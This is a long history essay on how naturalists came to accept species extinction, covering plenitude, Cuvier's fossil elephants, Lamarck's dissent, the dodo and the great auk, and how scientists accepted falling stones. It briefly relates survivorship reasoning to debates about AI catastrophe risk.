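# How scientists came to accept species extinction and asteroid impacts, and what that implies for AI risk

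## The beliefs that ruled out permanent loss in nature

A species is extinct when its last member has died. Biologists now regard extinction as the ordinary fate of species, and geologists accept that a large asteroid struck the Earth about 66 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs, apart from the birds. Until around 1800, European naturalists did not agree that species die out. From the 1830s until late in the twentieth century, most geologists favoured uniformitarianism, the view that processes still at work today, acting at about the same strength, explain the past. The asteroid hypothesis dates only from 1980, and many palaeontologists resisted it at first.

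In 2025 and 2026, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future (either of which is called "AI catastrophe" here). Neither has ever happened, and much of the argument is about how reassuring that should be. Naturalists around 1700 faced a similar question about animals. Many of them believed that extinction was impossible in nature, not merely unlikely.

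### The principle of plenitude

In *The Great Chain of Being*, the American historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy (1936) traced this confidence to Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue about the making of the world. Plato's maker is good and therefore free of envy, so he does not begrudge existence to anything that could have it. A world that lacked some possible kind of creature would be incomplete and therefore worse, so the maker creates every kind there could be. Lovejoy named this belief the principle of plenitude and defined it broadly, as the assumption that "no genuine potentiality of being can remain unfulfilled".

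Thomas Moynihan, a British intellectual historian who wrote a book on how people discovered the possibility of human extinction, argues that the principle of plenitude did more than religion to keep them from conceiving of it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest is that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger version is that it will happen reliably and repeatedly, and the strongest is that everything that can happen is happening now and always will be.

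These versions differ on whether a species such as the dodo can vanish. If every possible kind need only exist at some time, the dodo already has, and it may vanish for good. If possible kinds recur, it may vanish but must come back. If all possible kinds exist at every moment, it can never vanish. Someone who held the first and plainest version of plenitude could therefore accept extinction and still believe that nature contains every possible kind over the whole of time. Lovejoy found some eighteenth-century thinkers making this adjustment. They began to treat the full set of kinds "not as the inventory but as the program of nature", which unfolds slowly and in which some kinds have already come and gone.

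Before that change, most educated Europeans combined plenitude with two other ideas, which Lovejoy traced mainly to Aristotle. One was continuity, the idea that nature moves from kind to kind by tiny steps, as with the marine creatures that seem half plant and half animal. The other was gradation, the ranking of all things by their degree of perfection. Together, the three ideas formed the "great chain of being", a ranking from the barest existence up towards God with every position filled.

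The idea of a chain of being made extinction seem like a threat to all of nature. In Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man, Epistle I*, a poem of the 1730s, the links depend on one another: "whatever link you strike, / Tenth or ten thousandth, breaks the chain alike". Pope then imagines the Earth flying from its orbit and the planets running lawless through the sky. On this view, the world's survival proves that no species has ever gone extinct.

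### Aristotle and Lucretius

Moynihan relies heavily on Aristotle, whose argument does not depend on a benevolent creator. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle wrote, "Anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable." He reasoned that a thing can perish only if it has a capacity for not existing, and that this capacity requires some stretch of time in which the thing might not exist. If a thing exists through all of time, there is no such stretch, so it cannot perish. A little later, Aristotle applies this conclusion to anything that had no beginning and "has always hitherto existed".

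This argument is about existence in general. Aristotle discusses species in another work, *On the Generation of Animals*, where he reasons that an animal cannot be eternal as an individual but can be eternal as a species, so that "there is always a class of men and animals and plants". Together, the passages imply that species are indestructible. The weak point is the assumption that the past is endless. If time had no beginning, anything that could have died out has had unlimited opportunity to do so. If the past is finite, long survival is only evidence of permanence, and its strength depends on how long the species has survived and how carefully people have kept records.

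Lovejoy, by contrast, thought Aristotle had formally rejected plenitude, and quoted the *Metaphysics*: "it is not necessary that everything that is possible should exist in actuality". Later scholarship is more favourable to Moynihan's reading. *Medieval Theories of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a "temporal frequency" model of possibility, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka found in ancient authors. In this model, something is necessary if it is always the case, impossible if it is never the case, and possible if it is the case at least sometimes. Aristotle did not define the terms this way, but the model fits his discussion of eternal things and of general types of event. The two readings may be compatible if Aristotle allowed a particular thing to leave its potential unrealised but assumed that every general kind of possibility is realised at some time.

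The Roman poet Lucretius is harder to classify. He followed Epicurus in explaining the world by atoms moving without any divine plan. Moynihan quotes him as writing that there can be "no final instance of a dying kind", which would deny extinction outright, but M. F. Smith's translation of the passage contains no such sentence. Lucretius writes there that "in the totality of created things there is nothing solitary", to persuade the reader that our earth, sun and sea must have counterparts elsewhere. In a later book he writes that many species of animals must have perished when the world was young, because they lacked the cunning, courage or speed to survive and had no use that would lead people to protect them. Moynihan takes these animals to be failed monsters, but Lucretius describes the monsters, born without feet or mouths, before he turns to the species that died out.

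Lucretius therefore accepted that species could go extinct on this earth, but he had no concept of their extinction from the universe. He held that space and atoms are infinite, and that the same forces that assembled our animals must have assembled "many different peoples and species of wild beasts" in other worlds. A species that perished here would still have members elsewhere. This is a form of plenitude, though a more modest one than Moynihan's quotation suggests.

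### Why unbelief did not remove the barrier

Moynihan concludes that atheism or materialism may have been necessary for the modern idea of human extinction but was not sufficient. Lucretius had already removed the gods from the running of nature, so it is hard to argue that extinction became thinkable simply because belief in God weakened.

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, argues that before people could conceive of extinction without God, they needed a different concept of possibility. If "possible" means "sometimes happens", the claim that something has never happened but could is hard to understand. It makes sense only if an event is possible whenever its description contains no contradiction, whether or not it ever occurs. Moynihan credits this concept to religious thinkers, first the Persian theologian al-Ghazali around 1100 and then Islamic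 and Christian philosophers who wanted to say that God could have made the world differently.

The older habit of thought persisted for centuries after the new logic appeared. In the 1770s the French materialist Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, the human species would disappear irreversibly with it. Yet in 1796 the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace was still confident that civilisation would emerge again after a comet struck the Earth. He reckoned that the small chance of such a strike would add up over long periods.

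Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, an essay on this history, gives religion a larger part. In its account, Greek thinkers such as Xenophanes expected humanity to return each time floods wiped it out. Christianity then made even a temporary disappearance unthinkable, because it held that every soul was immortal and that God's plan needed people. Only the secularisation of the nineteenth century made permanent human extinction conceivable. This explanation is plausible for human extinction but works less well for animals. Moynihan dates scientific agreement on prehistoric extinctions to the 1790s, before that secularisation, so the loss of Christian belief cannot explain why naturalists stopped believing that species were permanent.

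Christians expected the world to end, but Moynihan argues that apocalypse and extinction are nearly opposites. In an apocalypse, God judges the living and the dead, justice is completed, and conscious life continues in another form. Extinction brings no justice, and the physical universe continues with nobody left to learn from what happened. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* adds that believers often regarded the apocalypse as inevitable, whereas an extinction might be an accident that people could have avoided. People who expected judgement had reason to repent, but little reason to study natural threats such as comets. Centuries of doomsday prophecy are therefore poor evidence that earlier generations had considered human extinction and dismissed it.

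### The case that fossils were too ambiguous

A simpler explanation for the slow acceptance of extinction is that the evidence was bad. A strange fossil shell showed that a species had died out only if the shell came from an animal, that animal differed from every living kind, and no population survived anywhere. A careful person could doubt all three around 1700. Medieval scholars had often taken fossils for jokes of nature, stones that happened to imitate living things. Even after naturalists accepted fossils as remains, nobody could search the whole ocean for survivors. Moynihan grants that no one had witnessed an extinction and that one cannot prove an absence.

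In his *Three Physico-Theological Discourses*, the English naturalist John Ray reported that philosophers and clergymen thought the destruction of a species "a Dismembring of the Universe". Today in Science History's *Dismemberment Quotes* reproduces the passage from the posthumous 1713 edition. Ray agreed that Providence watched over species, citing as evidence that none of the animals in the natural histories had been lost, however weak or hunted. But he acknowledged the objection that if fossils were real shells and bones, many species had disappeared. His only reply was that they might still be living in seas he did not know.

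Ray's passage supports both explanations. He believed on principle that species do not perish, and the evidence was too incomplete to refute him. Two of his contemporaries make it harder to accept either explanation alone. In the 1680s, Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley endorsed the idea that great geological upheavals had caused prehistoric extinctions. Evidently, belief in plenitude did not stop every learned person from accepting extinction, and the evidence was good enough to persuade at least a few. Their view remained on the fringe, though.

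### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

Ray was arguing from a lack of precedent when he observed that no recorded animal had ever been lost. Such arguments are common in disputes about catastrophe, and they are hard to assess because "unprecedented" has at least three meanings.

Sometimes an event seems unprecedented only because nobody has recognised earlier cases. Extinction seemed unprecedented to Ray for this reason, since the evidence of earlier extinctions was already in the rocks and in collectors' cabinets. People can correct this kind of mistake by looking harder for evidence or by re-examining what others have already found.

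Some possible disasters, such as a war fought with thousands of thermonuclear weapons or an AI catastrophe, have never happened. People have to reason about them from how they would work, from tests, and from past events that partly resemble them.

And sometimes, as with human extinction, the people an event would kill could not have observed an earlier instance. If there were many inhabited planets, some dangerous and some safe, every living historian would look back on an unbroken record of survival, even on the dangerous planets, because the planets where the record broke would have no historians. An unbroken record is therefore much weaker reassurance than it appears. It still has some value, and other evidence is available, such as near misses and the fate of other species. These meanings can also overlap. An AI catastrophe would be new, and if it killed everyone, it would also be something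 no human could have seen before.

### How a prior belief absorbs evidence

Probability theory offers a way to state what plenitude did to the evidence. Moynihan treats Thomas Bayes's work on the subject, which appeared in 1763, as essential to later thinking about risks without precedent, because it gave rules for assigning probabilities before any trials. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

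The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds a person holds before seeing the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose two naturalists examine the same bones and agree that such bones are 1,000 times more probable if species die out than if they do not. The first had put the odds of extinction at 1 to 10. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent, which convinces this naturalist. The second believes in the chain of being and had put the odds at 1 to 1,000,000. The same multiplication gives 1 to 1,000, or about 0.1 per cent. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet the second still disbelieves in extinction despite excellent evidence. If the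 prior is exactly zero, as it must be for anyone who thinks extinction impossible, no evidence can change it.

Lovejoy and Moynihan in effect describe prior odds, while the argument from ambiguous fossils concerns the likelihood ratio. With most of the seabed unexplored, a shell that matched no known animal was nearly as probable without extinction as with it. If its likelihood ratio was 2, even the open-minded naturalist would move only from odds of 1 to 10 on extinction to odds of 1 to 5. Finding more shells would help less than one might expect, because the single assumption that the seas hold unknown animals accounts for all of them. A stronger test needed an animal too large to overlook, and the French anatomist Georges Cuvier used animals of that size to make his case in the 1790s.

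## How naturalists accepted that species die out, 1768 to 1858

People had long dug up elephant-like tusks and bones in Siberia, and in 1739 Europeans found similar remains near the Ohio River in North America. No elephants live in either region. The Siberian bones came from woolly mammoths, and most of the Ohio bones came from mastodons, which had knobbed teeth and were more distantly related to elephants. Eighteenth-century writers often called both animals mammoths or mistook both for elephants.

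Naturalists who did not accept extinction could explain such bones in three ways. First, elephants might have lived in the north and moved away, or a flood or an army might have brought them there. Spamer and McCourt note in *Georges Cuvier* that people in Italy had attributed mammoth bones to the war elephants Hannibal used against Rome. Second, the species might have changed, so that the bones came from the ancestors of living elephants. Third, the animals might survive in country that no European had explored. To prove that a species had died out, someone had to rule out all three explanations for the same animal, which nobody attempted before Cuvier.

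### Hunter and the Ohio jaw

In 1766 George Croghan, a British official who dealt with the American Indians, visited a salt marsh near the Ohio River where large bones lay. The next year, *An Account of some very large Fossil Teeth, found in North America*, by Collinson and Croghan, reported the find to the Royal Society in London and called the remains elephant bones. Two weeks later, in *Sequel to the Foregoing Account of the Large Fossil Teeth*, Collinson admitted some doubt because one of the tusks had ribs near its thick end. He had gone to an ivory warehouse to see whether elephant tusks ever had such ribs.

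The anatomist William Hunter took the doubt further in *Observations on the Bones, Commonly Supposed to Be Elephants Bones*, a paper he read to the Society in February 1768. He had begun with one tusk and one grinding tooth. The tusk looked like an elephant's, but his brother John, who knew more comparative anatomy (the study of how the bodies of different animals correspond), saw at once that the tooth did not. It had large knobs, and its enamel formed only an outer crust, as in a human molar. Hunter then examined elephant jaws in his brother's collection, the teeth of the Queen's two elephants and many tusks in a warehouse. The best specimen was half of a lower jaw from Ohio with a grinder still fixed in it. He published drawings of this jaw beside an elephant's, to the same scale, so that readers could see the difference.

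Some evidence suggested that the American animal was an elephant. Ivory dealers cut and polished one of the American tusks and told Hunter that it was true elephant ivory. He replied that two kinds of animal must produce ivory. In Paris, the anatomist Louis Daubenton had compared an American thigh bone with an elephant's and attributed its much greater thickness to age, sex or climate. Hunter answered that the shape of the bone's head and the direction of its neck also differed from the elephant's, and he did not think those causes could explain so many differences.

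Hunter concluded that the Ohio animal was an unknown, meat-eating species. He wrote that one might regret its loss as a philosopher, but "we cannot but thank Heaven that its whole generation is probably extinct". He was wrong about its diet, and wrong that the Siberian bones came from the same species. More importantly, he had shown only that the animal was not an elephant, and gave no reason to think it could not still be alive somewhere in the American interior. His conclusion spread anyway, and the title of an Italian translation from about 1775, *Conghietture sopra l'esistenza ne' tempi andati d'un animale più grande*, described the species as lost.

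### Buffon and Jefferson

The Count de Buffon, who directed the royal botanical garden and museum in Paris, had endorsed Daubenton's view that the bones came from elephants. In *Epochs of Nature* (1778) he explained how they had reached the north. He argued that the Earth had begun as a burning mass and cooled from the poles, and that elephants first lived in what is now Siberia and moved towards the equator as the cold advanced. This was the most ambitious version of the migration theory, and it used the bones as evidence for a history of the whole planet. In the same book Buffon accepted that one animal, the owner of the largest knobbed teeth, had disappeared, but he treated it as a single exception and still attributed the other remains to elephants. According to a letter in Monticello's catalogue of Jefferson's library, he still held in 1785 that the mammoth and the elephant were the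 same.

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote the letter. He had sent Buffon his *Notes on the State of Virginia*. The two men already disagreed, because Buffon had written that the animals of the New World were smaller and feebler than those of the Old. WETA's *Paleontologist in Chief* (2024) recounts that Jefferson replied with a table of weights topped by the mammoth, which he described as an American animal with five or six times the volume of an elephant.

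Jefferson therefore agreed with Hunter that the animal was a distinct species, but he did not agree that it was extinct. He argued from plenitude, in a passage reprinted in Monticello's *Species Extinction*, that nobody could produce a case of nature letting a race of animals die out, or of her having made "any link in her great work so weak as to be broken". This argument had the same weakness as Ray's, because the bones in dispute might themselves be such a case. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Jefferson also reported an Indian tradition, which he had heard from a delegation of Delaware warriors, that the mammoth still lived in the northern parts of America. The tradition was not absurd, since no European had crossed most of the continent.

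The Kentucky settler John Filson had the same difficulty as Jefferson. He accepted that the bones came from an unknown animal, but asked, "Can then so great a link have perished from the chain of nature?" Hedeen quotes him in *Big Bone Lick*, a history of the Ohio site.

In 1799 Jefferson described the huge claws of an animal from Virginia that he called "megalonyx", and suggested that the interior had room for such animals and for mammoths. Four years later, as president, he sent Meriwether Lewis and William Clark across the continent and asked them to watch for animals thought to be rare or extinct. They returned in 1806 without having seen a mammoth.

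### Cuvier's argument of 1796

Georges Cuvier took up the elephant problem at the age of twenty-six, about a year after he arrived in Paris. He read his *Mémoire sur les espèces d’éléphans vivantes et fossiles* to the National Institute, the new French academy, on 21 January 1796 and again in public on 4 April. The historian Martin Rudwick translated the public version and Cuvier's other main papers on fossils in *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes* (1997).

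Cuvier began with living elephants. Most naturalists treated them as one species, though some had noticed that their molars came in two patterns. He compared a skull from Ceylon with one from the Cape of Good Hope. The Ceylon teeth had wavy ribbons of enamel across the crown, while the Cape teeth had lozenges. The skulls also differed in profile and in all their proportions. He concluded that Asian and African elephants differ more than a horse and an ass do. This gave him a measure of how much two related elephant species differ.

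He then applied the measure to the fossils. The jaw and teeth of the Siberian mammoth did not match those of either living species of elephant, and those of the Ohio animal differed even more. He judged that both animals differed from the elephant at least as much as the dog differs from the jackal.

That conclusion undermined the migration theory, because if the mammoth was not an elephant, nobody needed to explain how a tropical animal had reached Siberia. Cuvier pointed out that dogs live in cold countries and jackals in warm ones, and that the mammoth might likewise have been suited to the cold. Buffon's bones were therefore no evidence that the north had once been hot, and neither floods nor armies were needed to explain how they got there.

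He gave less attention to the possibility that species change. In the full text, printed in 1799, he wrote that if climate could alter the proportions of the skeleton and the inner texture of the teeth, then all four-footed animals might descend from one species, and natural history would have only fleeting forms to study. He was relying more on the needs of his science than on evidence, and this remained the weakest part of his case until he returned to it in 1812.

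The elephant paper hardly discussed whether the animals might still be alive. Cuvier asked in it what had become of animals of which "one no longer finds any [living] traces", but he did not argue that explorers would have seen them if they survived. He made that argument the same year, in a note on a twelve-foot skeleton that workers had dug up near Buenos Aires. From engravings of the bones, he identified the animal as a giant relative of the sloths and named it *Megatherium*, "huge beast". He wrote that it was scarcely probable that naturalists would have missed so remarkable a creature if it still existed.

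These cases also seemed to him to prove "the existence of a world previous to ours, destroyed by some kind of catastrophe". He later recalled, in a passage that Whewell quotes in *History of Geology*, that the finding about the elephants had given him entirely new views of the Earth and determined what he worked on for the next twenty-five years.

### Why bones were better evidence than shells

When Cuvier read the elephant paper aloud, he overstated his case by saying that fossil sea animals, too, differed from all living ones. The printed version leaves this claim out. Rudwick infers that shell experts had objected, since they knew of fossil shells that exactly matched living species.

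By 1800 he had turned this setback into a principle. In a paper that Rudwick translates, he asked whether the ancient species had died out, changed their form or only moved to a different climate. Fossils of large land animals could settle the question better than any others, because there are few such species, and naturalists already knew nearly all the living ones and had skeletons of most for comparison. With shells and fish, naturalists could still give John Ray's old reply that the species might live on in unknown seas.

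In 1804 the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck reported that an expedition had brought back from Australia a living species of *Trigonia*, a distinctive shellfish that naturalists had known only from fossils in old rocks. Anyone who had declared the whole group extinct would have been wrong.

By 1812 Cuvier had also assessed how thoroughly people had searched the land for large animals. He went through what Greek and Roman writers said about animals and concluded that they had known all the large ones in the Old World. Where they described animals that nobody could find, he looked for an error. He thought the unicorn came from reports of the rhinoceros and from pictures of antelopes in profile, which show a single horn. The early Spanish and Dutch accounts of America likewise included almost every large animal known there in 1812. In 150 years explorers had added only one, the bighorn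 sheep. If many large animals remained undiscovered, explorers should have been finding them faster.

This was an estimate, not a proof. Cuvier admitted that naturalists had not explored all the continents, and zoologists have found a few large mammals since, such as the okapi of central Africa in 1901. But anyone who denied extinction altogether had to believe that every fossil species was still alive, so a single lost species was enough to refute them. If each of ten large fossil animals had an even chance of surviving unseen, independently of the others, the chance that all ten did so would be 1 in 1,024. The chances were not wholly independent, because one unexplored region might shelter several species. Even so, each newly discovered large fossil species, unlike each new fossil shell, made it harder to hope that all of them would be found alive.

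### What the Paris museum contributed

Much of Cuvier's advantage came from working at the National Museum of Natural History, which had the best collection in the world. Hunter had compared his American jaw with whatever elephants he could find in London. Cuvier's two elephant skulls came from the Dutch ruler's natural history collection, which the French government had taken to Paris after its armies conquered the Netherlands. The identification of *Megatherium* also depended on the museum, since few other places, if any, held enough skeletons of sloths, anteaters and armadillos to show which animals it was related to.

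Cuvier needed the collection to identify fossil animals, whose skeletons are usually found as scattered and broken bones. He reasoned that the parts of an animal must fit together for it to live. Teeth made for slicing flesh go with a gut that can digest it, claws that can seize prey and limbs that can chase it, so one part is a guide to the rest. He compared this to working out the properties of a curve from its equation. But he conceded that nobody could have deduced from theory alone that all animals that chew the cud have cloven hooves. For such rules he relied on comparing many skeletons, and he tested the method on parts of known animals before he trusted it with fossils.

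His position also brought him specimens. In November 1800, when he was one of the two secretaries of the Institute's scientific class, the Institute printed his appeal to naturalists and collectors as a separate booklet. He listed twenty-three species he believed extinct, asked for drawings of any others, and offered to pay for them. Journals in Germany, Italy and England carried extracts, and replies came from all over Europe. He also employed men to look for bones in the gypsum quarries outside Paris. The bones he recovered there came from animals related to neither elephants nor sloths, including the palaeotherium, which resembled a tapir.

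Cuvier's official standing and political luck helped him get a hearing. The Revolution had broken up the old networks of scientific patronage, so an outsider could rise quickly. But his conclusions rested on evidence rather than rank. He published detailed engravings of the bones, which anatomists elsewhere could check against their own specimens. Buffon had been wrong about the same animals despite holding an even higher position in Paris.

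### The collected evidence of 1812

In 1812 Cuvier gathered his papers into four volumes, *Researches on Fossil Bones*, with a long introduction for general readers. By then he had classified the remains of seventy-eight species of four-footed animals, both mammals and reptiles. Forty-nine were definitely unknown to naturalists. He had little doubt that eleven or twelve others belonged to living species, and he left the remaining sixteen or eighteen undecided. Twenty-seven of the forty-nine unknown species were so unlike living animals that he put them in seven new genera (groups of similar species).

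With so many lost species known, a sceptic could no longer treat the mammoth as an oddity, as Buffon had treated the owner of the knobbed teeth. The species also appeared in a particular order. Around Paris, unfamiliar genera such as the palaeotherium lay in the older beds. Mammoths, mastodons and other lost species of more familiar kinds lay in looser deposits above, and bones like those of living animals lay only in the most recent deposits. Reptiles appeared well before any land mammal. This sequence would be hard to explain if all these species were still alive in some unexplored country.

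Some of the evidence did not fit Cuvier's claim that one event had divided an ancient world of animals from the present one. Cattle, deer and horses had left bones alongside those of mammoths, and he could not tell many of them from the bones of living species. The giant Irish deer was certainly extinct, yet its bones seemed to come from recent peat. In a paper of 1809, Cuvier answered that different species of cattle, deer and horses often have identical skeletons, so the ones that lived with mammoths might be extinct too. He also said that the Irish deer came from the beds beneath the peat. Rudwick accepts the point about skeletons but finds the one about the Irish deer much less convincing. Neither problem threatened the case for extinction itself, since the mammoth was gone whether or not cattle had survived the event.

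### Catastrophe as a separate claim

Cuvier believed that sudden, violent events had destroyed the lost species. The view that such events have shaped the Earth and its life later became known as catastrophism. It is easy to confuse with his case for extinction because he always presented the two together.

His direct evidence included a rhinoceros of a lost species, found frozen in Siberia with its skin and flesh intact, which suggested to him that the cold had come on very fast. Around Paris, he and the geologist Alexandre Brongniart found layers with sea shells alternating with freshwater layers, which he took to mean that the sea had repeatedly flooded the land. He thought the latest upheaval had happened only a few thousand years ago, and he cited flood stories from several ancient peoples, including the one in Genesis, as faint memories of it. He treated all these texts as unreliable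 and did not argue from the authority of the Bible. He never settled on a physical cause for the upheavals.

Cuvier's deeper reason for blaming catastrophes came from anatomy. He regarded each species as a machine so well fitted to its way of life that a slow change in its surroundings would make it move rather than die out. Rudwick remarks that Cuvier seems never to have considered that a species might dwindle gradually. If species were that robust, only a disaster could explain their loss. But a species can also die out because hunters, disease or a changing climate kill its members slightly faster than they can breed, and the fossil bones didn't rule that out. Geologists could therefore accept that his lost species were extinct while rejecting his catastrophes, and many later did, following Charles Lyell.

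### Lamarck's dissent

Lamarck, who worked at the same museum, was the leading expert on fossil shells and the most serious opponent of the argument. In *Zoological Philosophy* (1809), he granted that most fossils differ from living animals but denied that this showed any species had been lost.

He replied in part with the familiar argument that much of the Earth, especially the sea floor, remained unexplored. He then asked what could destroy an entire species. Humans might destroy large land animals, but he called it only a possibility that they had wiped out Cuvier's mastodon, megatherium and palaeotherium. Most fossils are shells, however, and he reasoned that people could not have wiped out sea creatures, so the differences between fossil and living shells needed another explanation.

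Lamarck's explanation was that species change. As climates and coastlines slowly shift, he argued, an animal's needs change and it takes up new habits. The organs it uses more grow, those it uses less shrink, and its offspring inherit the result. Over a long enough time, the descendants look like another species. Lamarck's theory therefore predicts fossil shells that resemble living ones without matching them, because the fossils are their ancestors. He added that naturalists had invented worldwide catastrophes to explain what slow change already explained, and that real earthquakes and eruptions were local.

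Cuvier answered in 1812 that if the palaeotherium had turned into some living animal, the rocks ought to contain the intermediate forms, and nobody had found any. He also looked for the limits of variation, and found that even in dogs, which vary more than any other animal, the joints between the bones and the shape of the teeth stay the same. Finally, he examined two- to three-thousand-year-old mummies of cats, ibises and other animals from Egyptian tombs and found them identical to living animals. He argued that people could judge what a long time would do only by multiplying what a shorter time had done.

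Lamarck had already answered Cuvier's argument from the mummies. He said that Egypt's climate had scarcely changed since the pharaohs, so its animals had had no reason to change. Cuvier's argument also has a mathematical problem, because the mummies could rule out only rapid change. If a bone lengthened by one part in a thousand every 3,000 years, nobody measuring a mummy would notice, but after three million years the bone would be about 2.7 times as long.

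Lamarck was right that species change, though not by the mechanism he proposed, and Cuvier was right that species die out. Most of those that have ever lived did so without turning into anything else. The two men argued as though accepting one explanation of fossils meant rejecting the other. Lamarck's theory explains why shells in successive layers resemble one another, but it explains much less well what happened to a giant sloth that nobody had seen alive and that had no descendants of its size.

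### Who changed their minds, and when

Linda Hall Library's *The Grandeur of Life* states that after the 1812 volumes "it was no longer possible to deny the reality of extinction". Moynihan puts scientific agreement earlier, in the 1790s. Both dates make the change seem slightly more sudden than it was. In 1812 Cuvier was still arguing against the hope that the missing species survived somewhere and the theory that they had changed into others, and Lamarck held to his alternative to extinction until he died in 1829. But most specialists accepted extinction within about twenty years of the elephant paper, and from then on they argued about why species had vanished.

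Naturalists needed different amounts of evidence before they accepted extinction. Hunter was persuaded within a year of seeing the teeth and jaw. Buffon conceded after about ten years that one species had died out, but he maintained that the others survived until his own death in 1788, before Cuvier had published anything on extinction. Jefferson accepted the anatomical evidence from the start, and only the hope that the animals were still alive held him back. He denied extinction in print in 1785, but in 1823 he wrote to John Adams that certain races of animals had become extinct. Between those dates, Cuvier's list of extinct species had grown and explorers of the West had met no mammoths. Even then Jefferson kept part of his older belief, supposing that a restoring power in nature made up for such losses.

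### The dodo and the great auk

All of Cuvier's lost species had died out before recorded history, and he blamed forces beyond human control. Naturalists took a further step when they accepted that people had exterminated a species in historical times and could do so again.

The dodo, a large flightless bird, lived only on the island of Mauritius in the Indian Ocean. Dutch sailors began visiting in 1598, and the last reports of live birds date from the second half of the seventeenth century. Nobody announced its extinction at the time. By the early nineteenth century, little remained of the dodo, chiefly a head and a foot in Oxford and a few pieces elsewhere, so some naturalists suspected that the sailors had made it up.

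In *The Dodo and Its Kindred* (1848), the English naturalist Hugh Strickland and the anatomist Alexander Melville established that the dodo had been a real species. They concluded that human settlement had destroyed it, through hunting and the animals that colonists brought with them. Strickland collected voyagers' accounts and old paintings, and separated reliable witnesses from writers who had copied one another. Melville studied the surviving bones and confirmed an earlier suggestion that the dodo was a kind of giant pigeon.

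Their case was stronger than any that could be made from fossils. There were written descriptions of the living bird. It could not fly, and it had lived on only one island, which was small enough for its inhabitants to know thoroughly, so no one could plausibly argue that it survived elsewhere. Its extinction could also be explained without a flood or earthquake. Even so, more than 150 years passed between the last sightings and a full scientific account of the loss.

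The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, took far less time. Sailors had killed it in huge numbers for meat, oil and feathers. As it grew scarce, museums and collectors paid more for skins and eggs, which gave fishermen a reason to hunt the last birds. In June 1844 a party landed on Eldey, a rocky island off south-west Iceland, and killed a pair. No one has reliably recorded a breeding pair since.

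The English ornithologists John Wolley and Alfred Newton did not know this when they sailed to Iceland in 1858, hoping to find living birds. They waited for about two months in a village on the coast opposite Eldey, but the sea was too rough for a landing. They interviewed local people, including men who had taken part in the last hunts. Wolley wrote down the year, members and catch of each hunt, and the catches had dwindled to nothing.

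Wolley died the next year, and Newton published their results in 1861. He would not rule out a surviving colony on some rock that nobody had visited. Unexplored places had also kept Jefferson hoping for mammoths, but Newton warned that if anyone did find the bird, collectors would soon finish it off. He went on to campaign for a ban on shooting seabirds in the breeding season, and the British Parliament passed one in 1869.

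## How scientists accepted that stones fall from the sky, 1768 to 1803

A meteorite is a piece of stone or metal that reaches the ground from space. While Cuvier was persuading naturalists that species die out, physicists and chemists were arguing over whether stones ever fell from the sky. Their evidence was harder to check than Cuvier's fossils, which anatomists could examine for as long as they liked. A fall was over in seconds, and usually only a few farm workers saw it.

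### Why the reports seemed incredible

Nobody could say where such stones might come from. Aristotle had taught that no small bodies exist beyond the Moon, and Isaac Newton wrote in 1704 that the heavens must be empty of all but the thinnest vapours, or the planets could not keep moving regularly. In *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, the geologist Ursula Marvin (2007) adds that most eighteenth-century scholars had given up an older belief that stones form from dust in the air. The remaining possible sources were volcanoes and hurricanes, which could hardly explain a stone that landed in a French field on a clear day.

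Reports of falling stones also reminded scholars of a superstition they had only recently discredited. Country people in much of Europe treasured "thunderstones", which they thought came down with lightning. Norwegian peasants used them to ease childbirth. One scholar of the time distinguished three types, according to *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, the American sociologist Ron Westrum's (1978) study of how scientists handled the reports. Some were fossils, some were prehistoric tools, and the rest were lumps of what looked like pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur, with a black crust. The scholar left these lumps for chemists to explain. Some of them really were meteorites, but scholars had shown that other thunderstones were fossils and tools, and none wanted to be taken in by a similar claim.

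Finally, the witnesses had little standing. People across thousands of square miles might see a fireball (a very bright meteor), and some of them would be scientists. Only people nearby could see a stone fall, so scientists were less likely to be among them. The French naturalist Patrin remarked that thousands of such witnesses had certified thousands of absurdities. Westrum thinks scientists were also protecting their control over what counted as a fact, because accepting events they could not check would let peasants, priests and lawyers decide part of what science contained.

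### The Lucé stone and the Barbotan fall

On 13 September 1768, harvesters at Lucé in north-western France heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss, and saw a stone plunge into a field. They found it half buried and too hot to pick up. The Abbé Bachelay sent a piece to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which asked three chemists to examine it. The most junior was Antoine Lavoisier, who later transformed chemistry.

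The chemists found 55.5 per cent "vitrifiable earth" (material that melts to a glass), 36 per cent iron and 8.5 per cent sulphur. They concluded that the stone was ordinary sandstone rich in pyrite, and that lightning had struck it where it lay. In their account, the bolt blew away a thin layer of soil and melted the stone's surface, but passed too quickly to heat the inside. This explained the thunder, the heat and the black crust, but not what the harvesters said they saw.

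Meanwhile the chemists received a second stone, from Normandy, which looked much the same. They inferred that lightning is more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite. A third stone, from Artois in the north, was also similar. In its official history for 1769, the Academy noted the resemblance and invited physicists to send in anything new. But the chemists' report appeared in full in 1777, and Westrum found that people widely took it as the verdict of science.

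On the evening of 24 July 1790, a fireball crossed southern France and exploded, dropping stones on several villages around Barbotan. The naturalist Saint-Amans, highly amused by the story, asked for an official statement. To his surprise, he received a legal document, signed by the mayor, stating that about three hundred people had witnessed the event. He passed it to his friend Pierre Bertholon, a physicist who edited a journal. Bertholon printed it, lamenting that a whole town council had certified folk tales and "a physically impossible phenomenon".

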